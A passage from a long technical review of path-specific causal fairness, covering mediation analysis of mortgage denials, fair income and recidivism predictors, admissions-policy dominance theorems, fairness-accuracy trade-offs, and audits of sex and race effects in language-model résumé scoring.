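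Rajamanickam also describes the 1.9 points as a lower limit for the natural direct effect, provided that worse finances never improve an applicant's chances, but that condition is not sufficient. Suppose half of all applicants have high debts whatever their race, and lenders never refuse them. The other half have high debts only if they are Black, and lenders refuse them only if they are Black and have high debts. If all applicants had the debts they would have had as white applicants, nobody would be refused, so the natural direct effect is zero. But if debts are drawn at random from those of white applicants, half of the second group receive high debts, and a quarter of all applicants would be refused if they were Black. The interventional direct effect is then 25 points, which is higher than the natural direct effect and so cannot be a lower limit for it.

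Mortgage records do not include credit scores, so Rajamanickam estimated them from the interest rate when a loan was approved and from the lender's stated reason when it was denied. Part of the mediator is therefore calculated from the outcome it is supposed to explain. If a lender refuses someone and cites a poor credit history, the method records a low credit score even if that reason was false, and some direct discrimination may then appear as an effect of finances.

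The classification of variables matters here too. Rajamanickam treats the income level and minority share of an applicant's census tract as unaffected by race, but acknowledges that segregation could make them mediators. Rajamanickam expects reclassifying them to increase the indirect effect and reduce the direct one, though the published figures do not clearly support this. If all the background characteristics were treated as mediators, the total effect would equal the raw gap of 7.5 points instead of 7.9. The direct effect would probably stay close to 1.9, because the method would average over white applicants' tracts instead of everyone's, and 92% of applicants are white. The indirect effect would then be about 5.6 points, slightly less than before.

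## Predicting income when only some causal paths are allowed

Knowing how much of a gap passes through each causal path does not determine which paths a prediction may use. Several research groups have built predictors that exclude only the paths the researchers consider unfair, and tested them on the Adult dataset, which contains US census records of 48,842 people. The task is to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

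*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) assumes the diagram below, in which "work" stands for occupation, weekly hours and type of employer. Age and nationality are background variables.

```
Sex -------------> Marital status, education, work, income
Marital status --> Education, work, income
Education -------> Work, income
Work ------------> Income
```

### Which paths researchers have disallowed

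Nabi and Shpitser disallow the direct arrow from sex to income and every path that begins with the arrow from sex to marital status. They allow the paths that run from sex straight to education or work. Chiappa and Gillam (2018) make the same choice in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*. In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) also disallow the direct arrow and all paths through marital status. They call marital status a "redlining attribute" because they see no justification for using it.

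Plečko and Bareinboim are stricter in an analysis of US government employees' 2018 pay. They disallow the paths through family status, education and work, and accept only differences due to age, race and nationality.

These choices can lead to opposite verdicts in very similar cases. Under Nabi and Shpitser's classification, if being a woman shortens someone's working hours, the resulting loss of income is unfair when the hours are shorter because of marriage but fair when they are shorter for some other reason.

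### Changing the training data

Zhang and colleagues first test for discrimination and then remove it from the records.

1. A program learns a causal diagram from the data by testing which variables are independent of one another. The developer supplies a rough order in time, so that education, for example, cannot influence sex.
2. To measure the direct effect, the developer calculates how many more women would have high incomes if sex were switched to male only in the arrow to income. For the indirect effect, the switch applies only to arrows that lead to income through marital status.
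3. If either effect exceeds 5 percentage points, the developer concludes that there is discrimination. Zhang and colleagues attribute this threshold to Britain's 1975 law on sex discrimination.
4. A second program changes the probability of a high income for each combination of characteristics. It looks for the smallest overall change that brings both effects within the threshold.
5. The developer generates new records from the altered probabilities and trains an ordinary model on them.

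In the Adult data, the direct effect was 2.5 points and the effect through marital status was 17.5 points. Altering the records reduced these effects to 1.3 and 4.9 points. Models trained on the altered records were 80.5% accurate, and their predictions for other people had effects of about 2.3 and 4.1 points. The method is designed to stop near the threshold, so more than a quarter of the original indirect effect remained in the altered records. The accuracy figure may be slightly too high because some people may have appeared in both the training and the test data. Zhang and colleagues used 65,123 records, which is exactly the total if the dataset's 16,281 test records are counted twice.

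They compared their method with an older one that alters the inputs until nobody can infer sex from them. The older method's training data passed the test, but sex still had an effect of about 17 points on its predictions through marital status, probably because the model was trained on altered inputs and was then given unaltered ones.

Nabi and Shpitser similarly object that cleaning the training data, as Zhang and colleagues do, guarantees nothing about new people, who still come from the unfair world. The objection is weaker here because the method changes only how income depends on the inputs and leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. The effects in the predictions also stayed within the threshold.

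Their other objection concerns effects that the data cannot determine. Suppose a developer disallows the path sex → education → work → income but allows sex → education → income. The calculation then gives one woman two educations, the same problem as the mortgage applicant's two neighbourhoods. Zhang and colleagues delete arrows from the diagram until the problem disappears. Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success", because the new diagram no longer describes how the developer believes incomes arise. They would rather calculate bounds on the unfair effect, or limit the combined effect of a larger set of paths that the data do determine. The second option works only if the added effects do not cancel the unfair one.

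### Limiting the effect during training

Nabi and Shpitser build the restriction into the model's training. Ordinary training often finds the coefficients that make the recorded data most probable. Nabi and Shpitser search for these only among coefficients that keep the unfair effect within set bounds.

They measure the effect as a ratio of odds, where the odds are the probability of a high income divided by the probability of a low one. In their model, the ratio is approximately

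exp(d + m × t)

Here *d* is the direct effect of sex on the log odds, *m* is the effect of sex on marital status, and *t* is the total effect of marital status on the log odds, including its effects through education and work. Without a restriction, the ratio was 3.16, so a woman's odds of a high income would have been more than three times as high if she had been treated as a man and had the marital status she would have had as a man. Nabi and Shpitser required a ratio between 0.95 and 1.05, which keeps d + m × t within about 0.05 of zero.

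The restriction also changes the model's distributions of marital status, education and work. A new person's values for these variables come from the real world, so they don't follow those distributions. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes this as a key difficulty. Nabi and Shpitser ignore the person's own values and average over the restricted model's distributions instead. The prediction then depends only on sex, age and nationality.

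Restricting the model reduced its accuracy from 82% to 72%, below the roughly 74% that Chiappa and Gillam describe as the accuracy of a dummy classifier on this dataset. The restricted model was therefore of little use for predicting individuals' incomes. Leaving out only sex kept the accuracy at 82% but did not remove the unfair effect.

Such restrictions do not always reduce accuracy so much. On the Broward County court records, Nabi and Shpitser limited only the direct effect of race on predicted re-arrest. Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%, compared with 64.0% when they left out race.

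### Correcting each person's record

Chiappa and Gillam keep the individual information that Nabi and Shpitser average out. When the model makes a prediction, they correct each person's record using the same three steps as a counterfactual prediction of law school grades, but they change sex only along the unfair arrows.

An invented linear example shows the calculation. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, M the years a person has spent out of paid work to raise children, H their weekly hours, and Y their income in thousands of dollars. U_M, U_H and U_Y average zero and stand for everything else that affects M, H and Y.

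M = 1 + 3A + U_M

H = 42 − 4A − M + U_H

Y = 10 + H − 2M − 5A + U_Y

The developer disallows the direct effect and all paths through M, but allows the path from sex straight to hours. One woman spent 5 years out of work and now works 30 hours a week, so the ordinary prediction is 10 + 30 − 10 − 5 = 25.

1. Infer the background terms from her record. U_M is 5 − 4 = 1, and U_H is 30 − (42 − 4 − 5) = −3.
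2. Remove the unfair arrows. Her corrected years out of work are 1 + 1 = 2. Her corrected hours are 42 − 4 − 2 − 3 = 33, which still include the allowed reduction of 4 hours.
3. Predict from the corrected values without the direct effect: 10 + 33 − 4 = 39.

The correction of 14 consists of 5 for the direct effect, 6 for M's effect on income, and 3 for M's effect through hours. If the developer had disallowed the path to hours too, the prediction would have been 43. A model that averaged over M and H would give all women the same prediction. Chiappa and Gillam also criticize Kilbertus and colleagues' procedure for removing proxy discrimination. In a case like this, that procedure would cancel M entirely, including the extra year that had nothing to do with this woman's sex.

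If the equations omit some way that sex and age affect M, that influence ends up in the background term U_M, and the "corrected" record still depends on sex. Chiappa and Gillam therefore train a neural network to infer a hidden variable for each characteristic that needs correcting, and penalize it when the hidden variables of men and women have different distributions. On the Adult data, the penalty began after 5,000 training steps.

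| Training steps | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | Difference between the sexes in the hidden variable for marital status (× 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.88% | 81.66% | 610.85 |
| 8,000 | 82.85% | 80.21% | 6.73 |
| 15,000 | 82.71% | 79.41% | 2.97 |
| 20,000 | 80.60% | 73.98% | 3.19 |

When the model's accuracy was 81.66%, the hidden variable still contained a great deal of information about sex, so the model was not yet fair. After 8,000 steps, most of that information was gone and the model was still useful. After 20,000, it was no better than a dummy classifier. A developer therefore has to decide when to stop, and accuracy alone does not show when the model has become fair.

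| What the method changes | Accuracy | Unfair effect that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 80.5% | 2.3 points direct, 4.1 through marital status |
| Coefficients | 72% | Odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 |
| Each person's record | 79.4% | No estimate, but nearly equal hidden variables |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because Zhang and colleagues allow a larger effect and reduce every variable to two values. Accuracy is also an awkward measure here because it counts agreement with recorded incomes, which contain the effect that the methods try to remove.

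### The effect an allowed path should carry

In the invented example, a model that predicted $49,000 for everybody would have no unfair effect, but it would ignore the difference in working hours that the developer had accepted as a reason for different predictions. A model can also exaggerate an allowed effect, as the résumé model did when the company prohibited a direct effect of sex. The three methods above limit effects through disallowed paths but don't specify how large the effects through allowed paths should be.

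The target comes from Plečko and Bareinboim's requirement, mentioned in the previous section, that an allowed path have the same effect on the prediction as on the outcome. Let c₀ and c₁ be two hypothetical settings that differ only in the value of the protected attribute along one path. A predictor satisfies *causal predictive parity* for that path if

E(Ŷ(c₁)) − E(Ŷ(c₀)) = E(Y(c₁)) − E(Y(c₀))

with all four averages taken over the same people.

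The list of allowed paths is called the business-necessity set, after a legal defence that a later section covers. In the model, it is a list with a one or a zero for each path. An auditor tests each allowed path for causal predictive parity and each of the others for a zero effect. The predictor passes only if every path passes.

In the invented example, women earn 31 on average and men 49, a difference of 18. The direct effect accounts for 5 of this, the paths through years out of work for 9, and the path straight to hours for 4. The table shows what happens as the developer allows more paths. The last column compares the recorded incomes of men and women for whom the model predicts the same income.

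| Allowed paths | Gap in average predictions | Gap in income at the same prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18 |
| Hours | 4 | 14 |
| Hours and years out of work | 13 | 5 |
| All, including the direct effect | 18 | 0 |

The first row satisfies demographic parity and the last satisfies predictive parity. If no path is allowed, the model predicts what a woman would earn as a man, so women's recorded incomes are on average 18 below their predictions. If every path is allowed, a woman gets the same prediction as a man only if her hours or years in work make up for the whole difference.

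No predictor in the table satisfies both criteria, so they still conflict, although Plečko and Bareinboim present the analysis as reconciling them. The analysis does give developers a reason to choose a particular point between the two criteria, provided they can justify the list of allowed paths.

A model can satisfy the condition even when decisions based on it violate the condition, because a cut-off can enlarge an effect along an allowed path. Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish weak and strong business necessity to address this problem, and argue that regulators need to give instructions about it.

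### A test on court records

Plečko and Bareinboim tried their procedure on the Broward County data. They imagined a court that accepts differences due to age and sex but rejects both the direct effect of race and its effects through offence records and charges. They adjusted the data to remove the rejected effects and trained a new predictor. The table shows how many percentage points each part adds to the rate for minority defendants, with 95% intervals.

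| Part of the gap | Re-arrest | COMPAS | New predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (rejected) | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| Indirect (rejected) | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 0.3 ± 2.0 |
| Spurious (accepted) | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 2.8 ± 1.2 |

COMPAS fails on both rejected parts, while the new predictor passes all three tests. The total gap is about 8 points for re-arrest, 17 for COMPAS and 2 for the new predictor. However, COMPAS was closer to predictive parity than the new predictor.

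There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, Nabi and Shpitser report that COMPAS does not use race as an input, but does use information such as family history and social status. The 6 points probably pass through inputs missing from the public records, so "direct" here means only that the effect avoids the recorded mediators. Second, the test for an accepted path checks whether the data show a difference between two effects. Small datasets rarely show one, which makes this part of the test easier to pass.

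Plečko and Bareinboim also built predictors for four lists of accepted effects, always rejecting the direct effect. Rejecting all three effects (direct, indirect and spurious) gave the smallest gap between the groups' predictions and the largest departure from predictive parity. Accepting both the indirect and the spurious effects gave the largest gap, the smallest departure from predictive parity and the most accurate predictions. Accepting only the spurious effect changed little.

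### Attributes such as age

These definitions compare two values of the protected attribute, which suits sex better than age. To protect against age discrimination, a developer would have to compare every age with every other. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) uses slopes instead.

A slope, or derivative, measures how fast one variable changes with another. Along a disallowed path, the product of the slopes of all the arrows must be zero for every person. Along an allowed path, each slope in the prediction system must equal the corresponding slope in the real process. If the developer models only the last step, from a mediator W to the prediction, the second requirement is

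∂Ŷ/∂w = ∂E(Y | inputs)/∂w

Edström and colleagues prove when a predictor can meet both requirements. If the direct effect of A is disallowed and the arrow from W is allowed, such a predictor exists if and only if

∂²E(Y | inputs)/∂w ∂a = 0

This means the attribute and the mediator must not interact. Suppose an extra weekly hour of work adds $1,000 to a 30-year-old's yearly income but $600 to a 60-year-old's. A predictor that does not respond to age must give the extra hour the same value for both people, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

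Plečko and Bareinboim, by contrast, argue that a suitable predictor exists for any list of allowed paths. The two results are compatible because Plečko and Bareinboim's condition concerns averages, while the condition on slopes applies to every person. In the previous section's invented court, a prior arrest adds 20 points to the risk of re-arrest in group 0 and 30 points in group 1. A score that adds 30 points in both groups has no direct effect and the required indirect effect of 6 points. It meets the condition on averages but overstates the risk of everyone in group 0 who has a prior arrest.

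When the condition fails, Edström and colleagues offer a compromise. They first train an ordinary neural network, then continue training with two penalties, one for slopes along disallowed paths and one for departures from the original slopes along allowed paths. The developer chooses the weight of each. In simulations without an interaction, stronger penalties improved both kinds of fairness together. When the outcome was a product of the attribute and other variables, improving one kind worsened the other.

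Edström and colleagues also applied the method to the Broward County data, disallowing the direct effects of race, sex and age. The version with equally heavy penalties stayed much closer to the original slopes for prior offences and the charge than the other restricted models did, though it did slightly worse on the disallowed paths. Its predictive performance was similar to theirs. For attributes with only two values, Edström and colleagues recommend the original comparisons, because slopes were sometimes a poor substitute.

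### Who decides which paths are allowed

Most papers on this topic leave the choice of which causal paths to allow to someone else. In *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), the choice depends on ethical standards, the domain and what the variables mean. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a physical fitness test, which may be appropriate for hiring construction workers but not accountants, even though the causal path from sex through the test to the hiring decision is the same in both cases.

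*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) observes that path-specific fairness lets institutions decide which paths are admissible. An institution whose model is under examination can therefore turn a failure into a pass by moving one variable to the allowed list. Plečko and Bareinboim expect social consensus and legal requirements to determine the list, and in their example a court does so. They acknowledge that their own choice for that example was arbitrary.

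People also have to agree on the diagram before they can classify its paths. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, applied three procedures for learning causal diagrams to the same Adult variables. Paths relevant to fairness were visible, absent or unresolved depending on the procedure. Zhang and colleagues' estimates for the Adult data rest on a single diagram learned in this way. In a summary for managers, a finding that one procedure detects no path from sex to income can easily become a claim that sex does not affect income.

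Zanna and colleagues propose that auditors record the assumptions behind each fairness claim, the variables they left out, and whether the conclusion holds under other plausible causal diagrams. They also want "unresolved" to count as a legitimate result. This would expose a convenient choice of paths, but auditors still wouldn't know which choice is right.

### When an allowed mediator results from discrimination

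Zanna and colleagues note that one analyst may treat a variable as a legitimate mediator while another treats it as a proxy for accumulated disadvantage. This disagreement matters more under causal predictive parity, which requires the prediction to reproduce the full effect along an allowed path rather than merely permitting an effect.

Suppose that, in the invented example, women work 4 fewer hours than men with the same years out of work, and that 3 of those hours are lost because employers give women shorter shifts. If the developer allows the path through hours, a predictor must lower women's predicted incomes to reflect all 4 hours. A predictor that lowered them to reflect only the 1 hour not due to employers would fail the test.

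The developer could avoid this by adding the shifts that employers offer as a separate mediator and disallowing the path through it. The woman in the earlier calculation would then get a prediction of 42 instead of 39. But this requires a record of the shifts on offer, or some other evidence of how large the employers' share is. The Adult data include the hours people worked but not the shifts they were offered. Without such evidence, the developer has to allow or disallow the whole path.

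Kusner and colleagues say they are mostly concerned with problems where many of the mediators are themselves unfairly affected. If every mediator is unfairly affected, it is consistent to reject all the paths, and the model should predict what each woman would have earned as a man.

Whether such a prediction is useful depends on the decision. An employer who used the corrected figure of 39 to set the woman's salary would undo part of her disadvantage. Nabi and Shpitser instead imagine a bank that uses predicted income to choose borrowers. Her expected income is still 25, so a loan sized for 39 could leave her with payments she cannot afford.

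## College admissions and the cost of causal fairness rules

Correcting a prediction for unfair effects can harm the person the correction is meant to help, as the oversized loan in the income example showed. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue that causal fairness rules often do this. They imagine a college that wants its students to graduate and also wants more students from an underrepresented racial group, which they call the target group. They prove that under most causal fairness rules, the college ends up with fewer graduates and fewer target-group students than it could have had.

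### The admissions model

The college sees only each applicant's race and test score.

```
Race -----------> Opportunities
Opportunities --> Preparation
Opportunities --> Test score
Preparation ----> Test score
Race -----------> Admission
Test score -----> Admission
Preparation ----> Graduation
Admission ------> Graduation
```

The value of admitting an applicant with race and score *x* is

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if in the target group, otherwise 0)

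The constant λ ≥ 0 represents how much the college values diversity. If λ is 1/4, a target-group applicant with a 50% chance of graduating counts as much as an applicant outside the group with a 75% chance. The college has a limited number of places and tries to maximize the total value.

Nilforoshan and colleagues examine two families of rules. The first family limits disparities between groups of applicants who would have similar results.

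- *Counterfactual equalized odds*: among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college admits the same share of each racial group. The same holds among applicants who would not graduate.
- *Conditional principal fairness*: the college admits the same share of each group among applicants who match on certain chosen characteristics, on whether they would graduate if admitted and on whether they would graduate if rejected.
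- *Counterfactual predictive parity*: among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted is the same in each group.

The second family, which includes counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, limits the effect of race on the decision. In the example, the path from race through opportunities and test score to admission is disallowed because it could reflect access to test preparation or cultural bias in the test. The effect of race through preparation for college is allowed.

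### When every decision-maker prefers another policy

One policy strongly Pareto dominates another if every decision-maker in a given set prefers it. In the example, the set contains everyone who values graduation and gives diversity zero or positive weight. The theorem covers any set of decision-makers who agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants of the same race, even if they disagree about how to weigh applicants of different races against each other.

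With such preferences, a policy can avoid being dominated only if it sets a cut-off for each group. If a college admits a weaker applicant and rejects a stronger one of the same race, everyone with these preferences would rather it swapped the two.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, some other policy strongly dominates any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness or path-specific fairness. "Almost every" is meant in a technical sense, as in saying that a dart almost never hits the exact centre of a board. The theorem assumes that applicants' values are spread smoothly, without large numbers tied at the same value, and that each group includes applicants worth admitting. For principal and path-specific fairness, it also assumes that the rule compares applicants within a finite number of categories.

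The proof for equalized odds works by counting the college's free choices. With two groups, the college sets two cut-offs, but the number of places determines one once the college has chosen the other. The college can use its one free choice to equalize admission rates among applicants who would graduate. Equalized odds also requires equal rates among those who would not graduate, and the college has no free cut-off left to adjust. If the second equality held by chance, a slight change in the pool of applicants would break it.

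Counterfactual predictive parity requires only that rejected applicants from both groups have the same average chance of graduating, so a policy can sometimes satisfy it without being dominated. This is impossible in a common case, where the target group has a lower average chance of graduating. With the same cut-off for both groups, the target group's rejected applicants would also have a lower average chance than the other rejected applicants. To equalize the two averages, the college must hold the target group to a higher standard and reject stronger applicants from it, which lowers both diversity and the number of graduates. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove this result for chances of graduating that follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

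### The simulation

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants for 50,000 college places, with a third of the applicants in the target group. In the simulation, target-group applicants have fewer educational opportunities on average and therefore lower preparation and test scores. Every fairness rule they tested led to a dominated policy. The table gives approximate figures calculated from their published equations, assuming test scores are normally distributed within each group.

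| Policy | Admitted from the target group | Graduates among those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Most graduates (λ = 0) | 8,700 | 39,400 |
| One test cut-off for everyone | 10,200 | 39,300 |
| Best policy under counterfactual equalized odds | 15,400 | 38,400 |
| Top-scoring half of each group | 16,700 | 38,500 |
| Highest value with λ = 1/4 | 18,400 | 38,200 |
| Lottery | 16,700 | 30,800 |

Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness both require the college to admit applicants by lottery, each with a 50% chance. The lottery admits about 1,700 fewer target-group students than the best policy for λ = 1/4 and produces about 7,400 fewer graduates.

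The loss under equalized odds is far smaller. Admitting the top-scoring half of each group dominates it, but the gain is only about 1,300 target-group students and perhaps 100 graduates. The theorem shows that a better policy exists, but not how much better it is. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018), a longer work by some of the same researchers, extends the spirit of its critique to rules that only have to hold approximately. That critique has less practical force for equalized odds, because the loss is small even when the rule holds exactly.

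### How a fairness rule becomes a lottery

A second theorem explains the lottery. Suppose the college admits 90% of high scorers outside the target group, a higher share than of any other kind of applicant. Counterfactual fairness requires that 90% of these same people would also have been admitted had they belonged to the target group, in which case some would have had high scores and others low ones. Since the college admits no kind of applicant at a rate above 90%, their average admission rate can reach 90% only if the college admits 90% of target-group applicants at every score.

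If low scorers outside the target group had belonged to it, 90% of them would have been admitted regardless of their score, so the college must admit 90% of them as well. Everyone therefore has the same chance of admission, which is 50% given the number of places.

The argument requires that the rule hold separately for each combination of race and score, and that an applicant with any given score would have some chance of getting any other score if they belonged to the other racial group. If the college also knows a trait that race does not influence, such as age, it may use that trait to choose students, but it must still ignore their scores.

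Nilforoshan and colleagues note that if belonging to the other group would change every applicant's score by the same number of points, the college could satisfy the rule with two cut-offs that differ by that number. The residual models of law school grades assume such a constant shift, but Nilforoshan and colleagues expect the effect of race on real scores to vary too much from person to person for this exception to apply.

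This exception doesn't apply if the scores depend partly on chance, as they do in the earlier example of imperfectly correlated test scores. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2023) shows that in a similar example, only a policy that treats all applicants alike is counterfactually fair.

The other exception concerns rules that do not hold separately for every combination of race and score, such as Nabi and Shpitser's limit on an average effect. The second theorem does not apply to such rules, though Nilforoshan and colleagues say that, under the first theorem, another policy typically still dominates one that satisfies them. However, the first theorem assumes that a path-specific rule compares applicants within at least two categories, so it does not cover a rule that limits only the average effect over all applicants. In the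 simulated college, a policy can satisfy such a rule without being dominated. Race shares no causes with the other variables in that simulation, so admitting the top-scoring half of each group makes the average total effect of race on admission zero. A college with λ at about 0.2 would choose this same policy, so no other policy dominates it.

### Whether a fairness rule should be judged by its results

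Someone may believe that a college must not let unequal schooling decide who gets in, regardless of the effect on the number of graduates. For that person, a fairness rule restricts the means a college may use, much as a ban on torture restricts the police. The theorem establishes agreement among a set of decision-makers that does not include this person. Jørgensen and colleagues answer that anyone who imposes a restriction has implicitly changed the utility function, as if forbidden policies had a value of minus infinity, and would do better to state the change openly. Their answer describes the disagreement but does not settle it. The restriction is hardest to defend for the lottery, because the group it is supposed to protect would get fewer places than under the policy with λ = 1/4.

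The preferred alternatives set different cut-offs by race, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that in a 2023 case against Harvard, the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race. According to *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, one of the Court's reasons was that the benefits claimed for diversity are too difficult to measure. Anyone who has to choose λ faces the same difficulty. A college limited to one test cut-off for everyone would admit about 6,500 fewer target-group students than under the lottery, so that policy does not dominate the lottery.

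The results also depend on what counts as a benefit. The value function counts every admitted student who graduates, including those who would have graduated from another college. In the simulation, a very well-prepared student might have a 95% chance of graduating if admitted and 92% if rejected, while for a less prepared student the chances might be 56% and 44%. Admitting the less prepared student adds four times as many degrees on average. Counting only added degrees reverses the ranking of the two policies, since the lottery adds about 4,300 and admitting the top-scoring half of each group adds about 3,900. The college could do better than the lottery by admitting the applicants in each group whose chances of graduating would rise most.

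Decision-makers may also disagree about how to rank applicants of the same race. One might rank them by test score and another by how much hardship they have overcome. The theorem does not cover this kind of disagreement, and a policy that the first person considers wasteful may be the second person's favourite.

### Choosing the weight on diversity

Nilforoshan and colleagues would build the college's preferences into the value function instead of restricting its policies, but they call λ an arbitrary constant. Jørgensen and colleagues propose a way to set it. People first choose *essential features*, which are features they would accept as grounds for a decision even if they differed greatly between groups. The utility function is fair if the protected attribute has no value of information for someone who already knows the essential features.

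Another simulation tested this on a pool of 100,000 applicants for 50,000 places. A third of the applicants were from a minority group. The college knew each applicant's group, test score and résumé score, and originally wanted only to maximize the number of graduates. With the test score as the essential feature, fairness required giving minority applicants a bonus equal to a 7-percentage-point higher chance of graduating.

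| | Original utility | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority graduates | 5,067 | 5,461 |

The bonus moved 2,057 places to minority applicants. Of the students who gained these places, 19% graduated, compared with 24% of those who would otherwise have had them, so the total number of graduates fell by only 97.

The method requires choosing essential features instead of λ. If graduation is the essential feature, the original utility already counts as fair and the bonus is zero. Jørgensen and colleagues reject that option because, if the college had no résumé scores, it would then require higher test scores from minority applicants than from others. They chose their essential feature partly by looking at the resulting policies, so the method still relies on a judgement about outcomes.

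### The accuracy lost along each path

A college or employer that is considering a restriction may want to know which part of it is expensive. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, calculate this for predictions. Let Ŷ^S be the most accurate predictor that removes the effects in a set S and keeps every other effect at its size in the recorded outcome. The *path-specific excess loss* of extending the set from S to S′ is

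PSEL(S → S′) = loss of Ŷ^S′ − loss of Ŷ^S

An invented example shows why the order of removal matters. Average salaries in two equally large groups differ by $12,000. Half of this difference is a direct effect. The other half arises because the higher-paid group averages two more years of experience, and each year adds $3,000. Within each group, experience has a standard deviation of two years. The table gives the increase in mean squared error for linear predictors, with salaries in thousands of dollars.

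| Order of removal | Loss from the direct effect | Loss from the indirect effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect first | 9 | 63 | 72 |
| Indirect effect first | 27 | 45 | 72 |
| Average | 18 | 54 | 72 |

Whichever effect is removed second adds more to the squared error, because the two errors then point in the same direction and squaring penalizes large errors heavily. Direct, indirect and spurious effects can be removed in six orders. Plečko and Bareinboim average over all six, which gives each effect its Shapley value, a standard way in game theory of dividing a joint result among contributors.

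The *causal fairness/utility ratio* is the reduction in the gap between groups divided by the loss. Here each effect contributes 6 to the gap, so the ratio is 0.33 for the direct effect and 0.11 for the indirect one. Removing the indirect effect causes a larger loss because the predictor has to ignore experience altogether, including differences between members of the same group.

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the method to three datasets. In the data on US government employees' 2018 salaries, with sex as the protected attribute, removing the indirect effect reduced accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect gave the best ratio of gap reduction to lost accuracy, narrowing the gap substantially with a small loss of accuracy.

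For the other two datasets, accuracy is the probability that a predictor ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. In the Broward County court records, removing the indirect effect of race lowered accuracy by about 12% and the gap by 5 percentage points. Removing the spurious effect, which comes from age and sex, lowered accuracy by 6% and the gap by 3 points. Removing the direct effect made almost no difference. In a set of credit card records, with sex as the attribute, only the indirect effect mattered. Removing it lowered accuracy by about 5% and the gap by 1.5 points.

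Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. In the credit data, however, they detected no tension for the direct and spurious effects, which were close to zero from the start.

A good ratio is also a poor reason to remove an effect. In the court records, the spurious effect has the better ratio. The imagined analysts propose a predictor that removes the spurious and direct effects but keeps the effect of race through offence records. The imagined court in Plečko and Bareinboim's earlier test on these records made the opposite choice. Part of the 12% may also be lost accuracy in predicting what the police will do.

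## Résumé screening by language models

The predictors in the earlier cases take a short list of inputs, and a developer can drop, correct or average over each one. A large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions about a document, scores a whole résumé at once. The mediators are in the text, and none has a coefficient that an auditor could inspect. A first name suggests sex, while a surname, address or school can suggest race, and a short job history may reflect years spent raising children.

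Removing the name from a résumé does not hide the applicant's group membership from a language model. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave language models nameless résumés written for jobs in Singapore. The résumés differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, but the models identified ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) then gave every résumé the same language entry. Nine models still identified the intended background 76% of the time on average, from descriptions of community work and interests.

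The two teams reached different conclusions about whether this affects decisions. Tan and colleagues found that models favoured résumés with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men. Chen and Xiao used Australian jobs and different models, and found that any common effect of background on suitability scores was below 0.13 points out of 100.

### Résumés that match the population

To measure indirect effects, an auditor needs applicants whose qualifications differ between groups as they do in reality. Real résumés rarely state race or sex, so Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, built 60,884 artificial ones from US statistics.

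1. They took the sex, race, age, state and education of working people aged 18 to 44 from the 2023 American Community Survey. The sample covers nurses, school teachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers.
2. They estimated years of work experience from a survey that follows US households over time.
3. They drew a first name from birth records for the person's sex and age, and a surname from census figures for the person's race.
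4. They used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé, with invented schools and job duties suited to the person's education and experience.

Everyone in PopResume's sample already has the job, so the differences in qualifications are between employees and may not match those between applicants. The first names carry no information about race, although many name audits rely on distinctively Black first names. The schools are invented, so they give no information about race beyond what the level of education gives. PopResume may therefore understate how much race affects scores through signals such as names and schools.

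### Two indirect effects

Yu and colleagues split the mediators into job qualifications (B), meaning education and experience, and demographic proxies (R), meaning name and state. They treat the path through B as a business necessity but acknowledge that others could classify the variables differently.

Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women. Let m(i, j) be the average score if everyone counted as a man along the direct arrow, but had the qualifications of group *i* and the proxies of group *j*. The two indirect effects are

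BIE = ½ [m(1, 1) − m(0, 1) + m(1, 0) − m(0, 0)]

RIE = ½ [m(1, 1) − m(1, 0) + m(0, 1) − m(0, 0)]

Suppose the four averages are m(1, 1) = 80, m(0, 1) = 74, m(1, 0) = 76 and m(0, 0) = 72. Men's qualifications then raise the average by 6 points with men's names and states but by only 4 with women's. As with the invented court, the result depends on the order of the changes, so Yu and colleagues average the results from the two orders. This gives a BIE of 5 and an RIE of 3, which add up to the whole indirect effect of 8.

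The order also matters because the two kinds of mediator can influence each other, for example when education depends on the state someone lives in. If the causal diagram is right, an analyst can calculate m(0, 1) from records using the formula from the pulse oximeter study, substituting qualifications for the oximetry values and proxies for the other measurements.

### Results by model, occupation and attribute

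Yu and colleagues asked four language models to score text résumés from 0 to 100 for a matching job description. The table gives the total effect of sex or race in points and, in brackets, the part that passes through qualifications. Positive numbers mean higher scores for men or white applicants.

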